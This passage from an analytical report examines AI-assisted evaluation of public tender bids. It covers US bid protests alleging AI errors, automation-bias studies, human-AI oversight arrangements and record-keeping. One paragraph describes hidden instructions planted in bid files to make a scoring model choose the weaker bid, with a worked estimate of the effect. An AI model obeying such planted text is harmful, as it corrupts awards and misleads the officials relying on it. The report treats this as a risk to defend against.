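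In the debriefing after a negotiated purchase, the agency must disclose the significant weaknesses it found in the losing company's proposal, the winner's overall rating and price, and a summary of the reasons for the award. It must also give reasonable answers to relevant questions about whether it followed proper procedures, but it may not compare the proposals point by point. The company then has only days to decide whether to protest, like a European bidder during the standstill.

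GAO reviews whether the evaluation was reasonable and consistent with the published criteria and the law, and a company's disagreement with a rating is not enough to win. The court reviews whether the decision was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Neither forum rescores the proposals. In fiscal year 2025, GAO closed 1,676 protests and upheld 14% of those it decided on the merits, most often because the technical evaluation was unreasonable. A significant number of protests never reach a decision because the agency agrees to correct the problem first.

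A company that proves an error must also show competitive prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. GAO accepts a reasonable possibility of prejudice, and the court uses a similar test. In October 2026, the court ordered the Air Force to redo a price analysis after finding "a greater than an insubstantial chance" that the protester could win an award, according to Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract*.

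In the help-desk tender, prejudice would be easy to show, because adding one point to B's score changes the winner. In a federal tradeoff, which isn't decided by adding up points, it can depend on the reasons the official writes down. Suppose the official chooses A and writes that B's plan isn't worth another 100,000 because it lacks weekend cover. B has a strong case, because it can point to the weekend cover on page 40 of its proposal. If the official instead praises A's handover plan and never mentions weekends, B may lose its protest over the same mistake.

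### TRAX and the missile range

In May 2025, the Army invited proposals for mission support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. It received three, including one from TRAX and one from Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract. The two subfactors in the first two rows below together counted for significantly more than past performance, and all the factors other than price together counted for significantly more than price. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the results:

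| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
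| Price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The source selection authority decided that Southwest Range's technical superiority was worth the extra $29.4 million.

The evaluators assigned TRAX a single weakness, which concerned how it would take over the existing workforce. They wrote that TRAX planned to do this by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX replied that the relevant section of its proposal described no such plan and that the proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness but called the error harmless.

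GAO agreed with the Army and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. The official had listed the weakness when comparing the two proposals, but cited only Southwest Range's strengths when explaining why that company was better. The weakness also fell under continuity of operations, which counted for significantly less than management and staffing. GAO concluded that the decision had not relied on the error.

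TRAX also challenged several of the strengths the Army had credited to Southwest Range. One was a plan to keep all of the current workers. TRAX pointed to a figure of 97% in Southwest Range's proposal, but GAO found that this described the start of the earlier contract in 2019 and that the company did propose to keep everyone this time. Another was a streamlined management structure. GAO compared the two companies' organisation charts and found that several of TRAX's departments reported through a deputy, a layer that Southwest Range did not have.

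GAO's decision never mentions AI. TRAX may still have raised the subject, because GAO states that it did not address every argument in writing.

TRAX sued in late July and asked the court to order a new evaluation and award decision. Its complaint calls the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*. The Army declined to comment on the case. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* adds what each side says about the use of AI. Much of the story is therefore still only TRAX's account:

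| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Army gave TRAX a weakness by mistake | The Army concedes this |
| The official who made the award did not use AI to evaluate proposals | The Army says so |
| The evaluation board used AI | Unknown. TRAX says the Army "refused to say" |
| AI invented the weakness and nobody checked it | TRAX alleges this |
| The weakness could have changed the award | TRAX alleges this, but GAO found otherwise |

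The evidence for a hallucination is thin. The word "mirroring" did appear in TRAX's proposal, so the evaluators seem to have attached it to the wrong part of the plan. A language model can make this mistake, but so can a tired person with hundreds of pages to read. In February 2025 the Army invited companies to develop an AI tool for evaluating proposals (*AI Enabled Source Selection Solution for Contract Proposal Evaluation*, 2025), but there is no sign that it used the result at White Sands. The Army's reported refusal to answer a question about the board is also weak evidence, since government lawyers often volunteer no more than they must.

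TRAX's argument that removing the weakness could have changed the result because the Army was paying so much more for the other proposal, reported in Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026), is not very convincing either. Without the weakness, Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one, and each company would have had four ordinary strengths. Southwest Range's price was 7.0% higher than TRAX's, and a similar premium has survived a protest. In a dispute over three other Army test centres, with the two companies' roles reversed, GAO accepted the Army's choice of TRAX at $780 million over Southwest Range at $725 million, a premium of 7.6%, according to Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026).

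TRAX's argument about Southwest Range's strengths is more promising. It says that the official simply adopted the board's findings, and that the Army's records don't show whether a board member or an AI tool identified those strengths. The strengths were the stated reason for the award, so an error in them could easily be prejudicial. But GAO had compared the examples it discussed with the proposals and found them reasonable. So TRAX needs either to find a strength that the proposal does not support, or to persuade the court that the award lacked the independent human judgment that federal rules require, even if the findings were accurate.

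The second route would raise a new legal question, and the answer probably depends on whether the board's members read the proposals. An official may normally adopt the findings of a board whose members have read them. If the members had forwarded a model's findings without reading the proposals, the official would have relied on a judgment that no person made.

### A similar error that overturned an award

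The Defense Intelligence Agency wanted analysts to support the military's Central Command in Tampa, Florida. Nine companies gave oral presentations, which the agency recorded. The contract would go to the company with the highest technical rating, provided its price was fair and reasonable. The agency chose General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) at $815 million over SOSi at $807 million and Amentum at $790 million.

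SOSi received only one negative finding. The evaluators said it had cited an obsolete military network, CENTRIXS, when answering a question about its expertise with video systems. GAO listened to the recording of that answer and found no mention of the network (*Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC*, 2026). The agency insisted that SOSi had referred to it but could not point to any passage.

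Owen (2026), a consultant at the law firm that represented Amentum, exaggerates slightly in *January 2026 Bid Protest Sustain of the Month* by writing that the finding rested on "words SOSi never said". A footnote in GAO's decision records that SOSi named CENTRIXS once, in answer to a different question, as an example of a network it could maintain. So the evaluators appear to have made much the same mistake as those at White Sands, attaching a word the bidder had used to the wrong part of its offer. Nobody alleged that AI was involved, which is another reason to doubt that such a mistake is a sign of AI.

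The two cases differ in how much the error mattered to the decision:

| | TRAX | SOSi |
|---|---|---|
| Protester's findings without the error | 1 significant strength, 4 strengths | 4 positive findings |
| Winner's findings | 5 significant strengths, 4 strengths | 3 positive findings |
| Did the official give the error as a reason? | No, the official only listed it | Yes |
| GAO's decision | Protest denied | Protest upheld |

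The official in the SOSi case had written that the references to old systems reduced confidence in the company, and that GDIT's presentation had no such problem. Without the error, both companies would have had the top rating and no negative findings. GAO could not tell which would then have ranked first, and it resolves such doubts in the protester's favour.

Amentum also won, but on a different ground. The agency had credited GDIT for plans to improve the skills of the existing workforce and faulted Amentum for not mentioning this in its training plans. But Amentum discusses "upskilling" for about half a minute on the recording. GAO found that the agency seemed to have held Amentum to a stricter standard. GDIT argued that Amentum could not have suffered prejudice if even one of the negative findings about it was valid. GAO rejected this because the official had relied on the disputed findings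 to rank the companies.

GAO recommended that the agency evaluate the proposals again, make a new decision and pay both companies' protest costs. It also recommended that the agency terminate GDIT's order if another company wins.

GAO's approach to prejudice is reasonable, because rerunning every purchase over a harmless slip would be expensive. But it depends heavily on what the official chose to write. If a false weakness influences an official who then explains the award only by the winner's strengths, the error is much harder to challenge. A language model that drafts award decisions could unintentionally make this more common, because its explanation may omit some of what influenced the official. A draft that repeats every finding at length, though, would give losing companies more to attack.

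### Salient CRGT's abandoned claim

Salient's case was weak for reasons unrelated to AI. It had competed to provide cloud services for the government's background-check system, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs. The agency chose another company, Omni, in June 2025. Salient protested, and the agency agreed to evaluate both offers again. Omni won again, with the top rating on all three technical factors and a price of $472 million. Salient had the lowest rating on two of those factors and a price of $550 million.

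In its second protest, Salient alleged that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency answered that "human evaluators" had assessed the offers. Salient did not respond to that statement in its next filing, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in a footnote to its decision, *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026).

Salient could have responded to the agency's answer by asking whether the evaluators had used an AI model and for what, since a human evaluator can ask a model to summarise an offer or draft a list of its weaknesses. But the answer might not have helped Salient. GAO noted that even if both of Salient's low ratings had been raised to the highest level, its ratings would only have equalled Omni's, and its price was $78 million higher. The agency had already declined to pay extra for another offer with the same ratings as Omni's.

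The case therefore sets no precedent on whether AI may evaluate proposals. Its main lesson for other companies is that they have to keep pursuing an allegation about AI after the agency denies it.

### Must a company prove that the agency used AI?

A company often doesn't need to know whether AI made the error. SOSi won without explaining why the evaluators had misheard it. If an agency faults B for having no weekend cover, B can point to page 40 to show that the finding is false. B would then only have to show prejudice.

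Proof of AI use matters more when the finding is a matter of opinion, such as a view that B's plan is "not innovative", or when the company argues, as TRAX does, that no person exercised judgment. Such proof is hard to get. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies check the debriefing for generic or repetitive phrases, false statements about the proposal, and criticisms unrelated to the published criteria. It also suggests checking the evaluators' notes for stray instructions to a model.

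A stray instruction would be strong evidence of AI use. The other signs are weaker because officials used stock phrases such as "lacks sufficient detail" long before language models existed, and they often work from templates. SOSi's evaluators, with no known help from AI, also made a false statement about a proposal. These weaker signs justify asking whether AI was used, but a protest that rests on them alone may fail at the outset.

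GAO requires protesters to make "credible allegations that are supported by evidence", a requirement it repeated in *The JAAW Group, LLC* (July 2026). That protest is one of the newest to involve automation, though the software only checked file names. JAAW complained that an Army portal had rejected its proposal because the portal and the solicitation required different file names. JAAW's own screenshots showed that the requirements matched and that it had not followed them. In two attempts, it misspelled the bidding company's name. The Army said more than 1,300 other bidders had successfully submitted proposals.

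JAAW had done better in May, when it complained that the same portal was malfunctioning. The Army fixed the portal and extended the deadline, and GAO closed the case without a ruling. A company can use a few screenshots to show what a rule-based portal did, but when a language model marks a company down, the company usually sees only the final text of the finding.

Besides its successful claim, SOSi alleged that the agency had examined its presentation more strictly than GDIT's. GAO dismissed this as "unsupported speculation" because SOSi's initial protest offered no facts to support it. GAO would probably also dismiss an allegation that an agency must have used a chatbot if the protester offered no supporting facts.

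A company that an agency has disqualified may also be unable to challenge the award in court. In March 2026, the Court of Federal Claims held that United Defense could not challenge the award of an Army intelligence contract because the Army had found its proposal technically unacceptable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Intelligence Contract Protest Rejected for a Lack of Harm* (2026). If an AI model's mistake led to the disqualification, the company would need to overturn that finding before it could challenge the choice of winner.

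The simplest remedy is for agencies to disclose in the solicitation that they will use AI. Alan Chvotkin, a government-contracts lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, expects companies to press for this and hopes agencies will also explain how people checked the results, though he does not expect agencies to reveal much. With disclosure, a losing bidder would at least know what to ask in its debriefing, and an agency that had promised a human check would have to show that one took place.

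### Do the prompts and outputs belong in the record?

After a company protests, the agency must produce the documents behind its decision. If they are confidential, GAO can issue a protective order that lets the company's outside lawyers read them but not share the contents with their client. These lawyers are often the first people outside the government who could spot a model's output among the evaluators' papers.

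No published ruling seems to settle whether an agency must keep the instructions it gave a model and the answers it received. An agency would probably compare these records to an evaluator's rough notes. GAO has generally not required agencies to keep every worksheet, as long as the final evaluation report explains the result.

That comparison is reasonable if evaluators used a model to find passages and then wrote their own findings. It is much weaker if they copied the model's findings into the report, because the evaluation then comes from the model's output and perhaps nobody on the board can explain it.

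Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, hopes TRAX can force the Army to hand over information about its AI if the case survives a motion to dismiss. That may be optimistic, because the court normally decides bid protests on the agency's own record and allows further evidence only when it could not otherwise review the decision properly. TRAX's best argument for more evidence is the gap it describes in the record, which apparently doesn't show who or what identified the strengths. The court could ask the Army for a short sworn statement on whether the board used AI, which would take little effort and might end the dispute.

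No decision so far has required agencies to prove that a human meaningfully reviewed whatever AI produced, although Rushing also says that they now have to. The protesting company still has to show that the evaluation was unreasonable. In the TRAX protest, GAO compared the findings with the proposals without asking who had written the findings.

An agency can still lose a protest because its records are missing. In the SOSi decision, GAO repeated that an agency without documents to support its evaluation "bears the risk" that GAO will find the evaluation unsupported. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) reports that the court likewise blocked an Army order in January 2026 because the technical evaluation did not explain enough for a judge to review it. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful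 protest over AI evaluation will succeed because of poor documentation of this kind. It also warns that the "reasoning" some models display is probably no substitute for an official's documented judgment, because studies show that it doesn't necessarily relate to the final output.

What happens when an agency has deleted a model's outputs will therefore depend on the type of error. Suppose the US Special Operations Command, which told bidders that its tool's reports are not saved, evaluated the help-desk proposals:

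- If the final report says that B offers no weekend cover, the deletion hardly matters, because B's proposal disproves the finding.
- If the report gives B a low rating without saying why, the deletion hurts the agency, which has nothing else to support the rating.
- If the report never mentions weekend cover because the model left it out of its summary, the deletion mostly hurts B.

The last situation is the hardest for a losing company. GAO generally does not require an agency to explain why it did not give a proposal a particular strength. If the evaluation doesn't mention weekend cover, the evaluators could have read page 40 and been unimpressed, or they could have missed it. The deleted summary could have shown which of these happened. B could still win, as Amentum did, if the agency had praised A for a nearly identical feature, but B would need access to the record to find out.

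Congress is discussing changes that could make it harder for protesters to get access to the record. According to Hadeka's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop*, they include "enhanced pleading" and making losing protesters pay costs. Stricter pleading rules would discourage careless protests, including those that companies write with AI. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* describes five cases at the Court of Federal Claims in which people without lawyers misused generative AI. All five lost, and two had cited the same nonexistent case. However, stricter pleading rules would also require a company with a genuine complaint about an AI evaluation to present more evidence at the start, when most of it is still in the agency's files.

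## Is human sign-off a real safeguard, and what records does it need?

Many of the rules and plans described so far, including Italy's ban on decisions by algorithm alone, address worries about automation by keeping a person in charge. The TRAX lawsuit points to the weakness of this approach, since an official can sign an award even if nobody has checked the findings behind it.

Experiments suggest that reviewers catch few errors when they only sign off on a model's output. They do better when they judge a bid before seeing that output, and when a second person settles disagreements.

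### How often do people catch a model's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured it in work similar to that of public officials. In the study, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food-assistance rules. Most saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

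Caseworkers without a chatbot correctly answered 38% of the questions for which the researchers had prepared a wrong suggestion. Seeing a wrong suggestion roughly halved that score, while seeing a correct one raised it to 73%. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, although there were only four of these. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), so they could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

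Training people in AI does not reliably stop them from accepting its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Their accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

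The experiment closest to bid scoring took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 other screeners decide which of 48 health proposals should advance. Screeners worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with that recommendation and written reasons for it. The reasons made them follow the recommendation 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, and experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

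The same researchers' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that screeners with AI made better decisions than those without it, but that the AI's written reasons did not improve decisions further. Those reasons may have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals that had high potential. Procurement law requires reasons for a score, but a model's fluent reasons seem to make officials less critical of the model. An authority could reduce this conflict by showing officials the model's reasons only after they have written their own.

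Some studies are more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. But the experiments tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. People who trust both equally could still accept bad advice from either. The civil servants also took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used by the Dutch tax authorities, which may have made them unusually wary.

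Expertise and a real stake in the task also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own job. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, physicians' notes showed no detectable sign of copying from the model's assessments.

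Experiments with planted errors therefore probably overstate how often an experienced evaluator would accept a false finding. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even the very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), public-policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do the checking expected of them. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. He wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* supports part of this criticism.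 It finds limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI, but strong evidence that oversight makes people more willing to adopt AI.

Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, and an authority could meet it with a simple test. It could plant 20 false findings in the model's output on old bids, as the physician trial did with diagnoses, and count how many its officials correct. If they correct six, the authority knows that its officials miss most errors when they sign off.

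### Can a person and a model together beat either alone?

People assisted by a model often do better than people working alone but worse than the model alone. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without a chatbot and 76% with a nearly perfect one, but they would have scored at least 96% by copying all of its answers. Similarly, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although it performed well alone.

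The best evidence for combining human and AI judgment comes from a method in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this method by reanalysing more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

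Picking the better of two bids is also a choice between two answers, so the method can be adapted to tenders. Let *h* be the chance that one evaluator picks the better bid and *m* the chance that the model does. If their errors are independent, the method picks the better bid with probability

h² + 2h(1 − h)m

The better bid wins if both people would choose it, or if only one would and the model agrees with that person. When *m* is one half, the formula reduces to *h*, so a model that guesses adds nothing, but any more accurate model helps. On one of the datasets, which asked whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. The formula gives 95% for the combination.

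The gain would probably be smaller for bids, judging by the British grant applications, where a model and the human scores agreed on the better of two only about 60% of the time. If evaluators are right 70% of the time and the model 60%, the combination is right 74% of the time. Replacing the model with a second evaluator who is also right 70% of the time would give 78%. The errors also won't be fully independent, since a well-written but empty staffing plan can impress both a person and a model.

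### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares four arrangements by the errors they catch and by how many times a person has to read each bid in full. The figure for independent scoring is based on how often Berger and colleagues needed a tiebreaker on other tasks. The other entries are inferences from the experiments.

| Arrangement | Tends to catch | Tends to miss | Full human readings per bid |
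|---|---|---|---:|
| The human scores and the model checks | Overlooked passages and factual slips | Errors that the model doesn't flag or the evaluator won't correct | 1, plus time to check warnings |
| The model drafts and the human edits | False statements that the human looks up | Whatever the draft leaves out | 0 to 1 |
| Both score independently and a second person resolves differences | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors that both make | About 1.2 to 1.5 |
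| The model scores and the human signs | Obvious nonsense | Most other errors | Close to 0 |

**The human scores and the model checks.** ICLR, a large AI conference, tried something similar in 2025. After reviewers submitted their reviews of papers, a model sent some of them suggestions they could ignore (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and the experiment produced more informative reviews, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

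Evaluators who score a bid before seeing the AI's score tend to keep their own judgment, even when it is wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right, but switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right. A model that checks bids should therefore give the evaluator something easy to verify. "The bid offers weekend cover on page 40, but you noted that it offers none" is much harder to dismiss than "this bid deserves 56".

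The model should also look for missed passages without seeing the evaluator's score. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) finds that an earlier false verdict can change a model's verdict, even when the model can inspect the evidence. Telling a model to ignore earlier verdicts is an imperfect fix because it can also remove helpful corrections.

**The model drafts and the human edits.** Officials start with a finished text, but they may leave errors in place because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so required extra work. An authority can respond by making it as easy to reject a finding as to accept it, and by requiring a short reason for both.

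The time saved is uncertain. The US state of Georgia reported cutting evaluation time by nearly half, while the caseworkers in Los Angeles took about as long per question with a chatbot as without one (37 and 38 seconds). With bids of several hundred pages, most of the saving would have to come from reading less, but officials can't notice that a draft omits something on a page they haven't read. If they do read every page, having the model draft first saves little time and exposes them to its opinion before they have formed their own.

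**An evaluator and a model score independently.** In the help-desk tender, each would score both staffing plans. If they chose different winners, a second evaluator would read both bids without knowing who had chosen which. This uses expensive experts only where they are most likely to matter. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds that the method needs 28 to 44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote among people. Where the law requires a panel to score every bid, the authority would have to add the model to the panel and would not save on evaluators.

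Independent scoring remains vulnerable to manipulation, so the authority still has to screen bid files for hidden instructions. If a hidden instruction makes the model choose the weaker bid every time, and evaluators are right 70% of the time, the weaker bid wins 51% of the time instead of 30%, because it gets a second chance whenever the first evaluator rejects it.

**Having a human sign off on a model's scores** is the cheapest arrangement and the weakest check. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals accepted the advice 55% of the time whether the AI was discriminatory or fair, so although they often rejected advice, they were no more likely to reject it when the AI was discriminatory.

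Human sign-off may become a weaker safeguard as the AI becomes more accurate. An official who checks 200 correct findings in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research which finds that motivating people to check an AI is harder and more expensive when the AI rarely fails. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people can for this reason do worse work with a more accurate algorithm than with a less accurate one.

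A passive signature arguably does no harm if the model is better than the official, but this defends the model's accuracy rather than the signature. Overriding a good system can make things worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to a hiring test tended to hire worse employees. However, there is little evidence that models score the quality of bids better than people. Passive sign-off also carries a legal risk because, as *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* points out, officials who defer to a system may unlawfully restrict their own discretion or hand it to a software developer.

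MIT Solve screens applications with a tool that sorts them into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and staff must decide those in the last group (MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*). The programme reports that the tool halved screening time for more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours by hand (MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*). Screening by hand would therefore have taken only about four minutes per application, so the saving may not carry over to long bids. In a tender, a person should also confirm every "Fail", because a wrong one removes a bidder from the competition, while the panel can still catch a wrong "Pass" when it reads the bid.

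For a large contract decided partly on quality, a model seems best used to score bids independently. For a small one, it may be enough for a person to score the bids and a model to check the scores. Having a person sign off on a model's output makes sense mainly for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a bidder submitted a certificate.

### Will evaluators keep to the rules?

If an arrangement depends on people not looking at a model's answer, telling them not to look is not enough. For ICML 2026, another large AI conference, the organisers assigned reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them only for tasks such as understanding a paper and polishing text. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in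 a way it prohibited. The reviewers often blamed their workload and uncertainty about what was allowed, and procurement officials may well give the same reasons.

The choice of policy had almost no effect on the share of papers the conference accepted (27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy). This doesn't show that the models were harmless, because many reviewers ignored the ban, which made the two groups more alike, and different papers can be accepted even when the overall rate stays the same.

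A contracting authority can have its software hide the model's score until the evaluator has submitted their own. The authority can't stop evaluators from pasting bids into a chatbot on their phones, so offering an approved tool for tasks such as finding a passage also helps.

### What should the evaluation record contain?

Published guidance covers parts of the record. George Mason University recommends records of how evaluators used a tool, what it produced, what they accepted or rejected, and how they reached their conclusions. The UK government's guidance for human panels requires a reason for every changed score. The White House memo on federal AI calls for high-impact systems to be traceable where possible, but leaves the details to agencies. None of these covers everything a reviewer would need to test an AI-assisted award, so several rows below are inferences from the errors and legal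 duties described in earlier sections.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can test with it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model, exact version and settings | Whether the same system scored every bid | Version control is George Mason University's advice to suppliers; the rest is inferred |
| All instructions and scoring guides, with dates | Whether someone added a criterion or changed the method after opening the bids | Inferred from EU case law |
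| Original files and the exact input to the model | Whether pages were missing, text was hidden or the model saw the prices | Inferred |
| Every run, including discarded ones, with times | Whether someone picked a convenient result | George Mason University recommends keeping outputs; keeping discarded runs is inferred |
| The passage and page behind each finding | Whether the finding is true | Georgia's practice; inferred as a general duty |
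| Each evaluator's score before and after seeing the model's, with reasons for changes | Whether a person exercised judgment | UK guidance on changed scores; the separate "before" score is inferred |

The record should also show when each evaluator opened each bid. That can't prove anyone read the bid carefully, but a reviewer should know if an official approved a 300-page bid without opening it.

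The authority should keep all these records until every time limit for a challenge or a damages claim has expired and any pending case has ended. The EU directive requires authorities to keep documentation of the procedure for at least three years after the award, though national limits on damages claims may run longer. The US Special Operations Command's plan not to save its tool's reports would not meet this standard.

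The authority should hold the record, not the AI supplier. Bids contain trade secrets, and George Mason University warns that a supplier might retain them or use them to train its models. If the supplier has to delete its copies, the authority must export the outputs first. The authority should also get a contractual right to use the same model version for as long as a challenge is possible, or choose a model it can store.

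### What can a rerun prove?

If the authority has stored the model along with code that always gives the same output for the same input, a rerun should reproduce the score exactly. If it doesn't, something in the record is wrong or missing. An identical result confirms that the record is complete, but the score could still be wrong because a model can repeat the same mistake.

When outputs vary, one rerun proves very little. Suppose the city recorded 52 quality points for A and 55 for B, and a court's expert scores B's bid once more and gets 56. B would have won with that score, but another run might give 54. The expert should run the model many times on both bids. Suppose 100 runs on each give an average of 52.0 for A and 56.2 for B, with a standard deviation of one point. About one run in nine would give B 55 or less, so the recorded score is unremarkable. But B needs a lead of only 3.64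 quality points to win, and its average lead is 4.2. B would have won about 65% of the time if the model had scored each bid once, and almost certainly if the city had averaged many runs. The reruns show that B lost because of random variation in the scoring, though they don't prove that B's plan is better.

Rerunning the scoring is a poor way to detect fraud in a single tender. An official who wanted B to lose could score its bid ten times and keep the lowest result, which would typically be about 1.5 points below the average. One honest run in 16 is at least that low, so the official could plausibly blame chance. An auditor with the log of discarded runs would see the manipulation immediately. Without the log, the auditor could still find a pattern by rerunning 20 of the official's tenders, because honest scores would fall on both sides of the average.

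The expert would learn little about the original score by running a newer version of the model, because the version change alone can shift scores by more than the gap between A and B. The expert could still use the new version to search for overlooked passages, since anyone can check page 40 once they know to look there.

Rerunning the model also cannot show what an official did with its output. If the model gave B 56 points and the official lowered the score to 55, the expert can reproduce the 56 without learning why the official changed it. The court needs the reason the official wrote down at the time.
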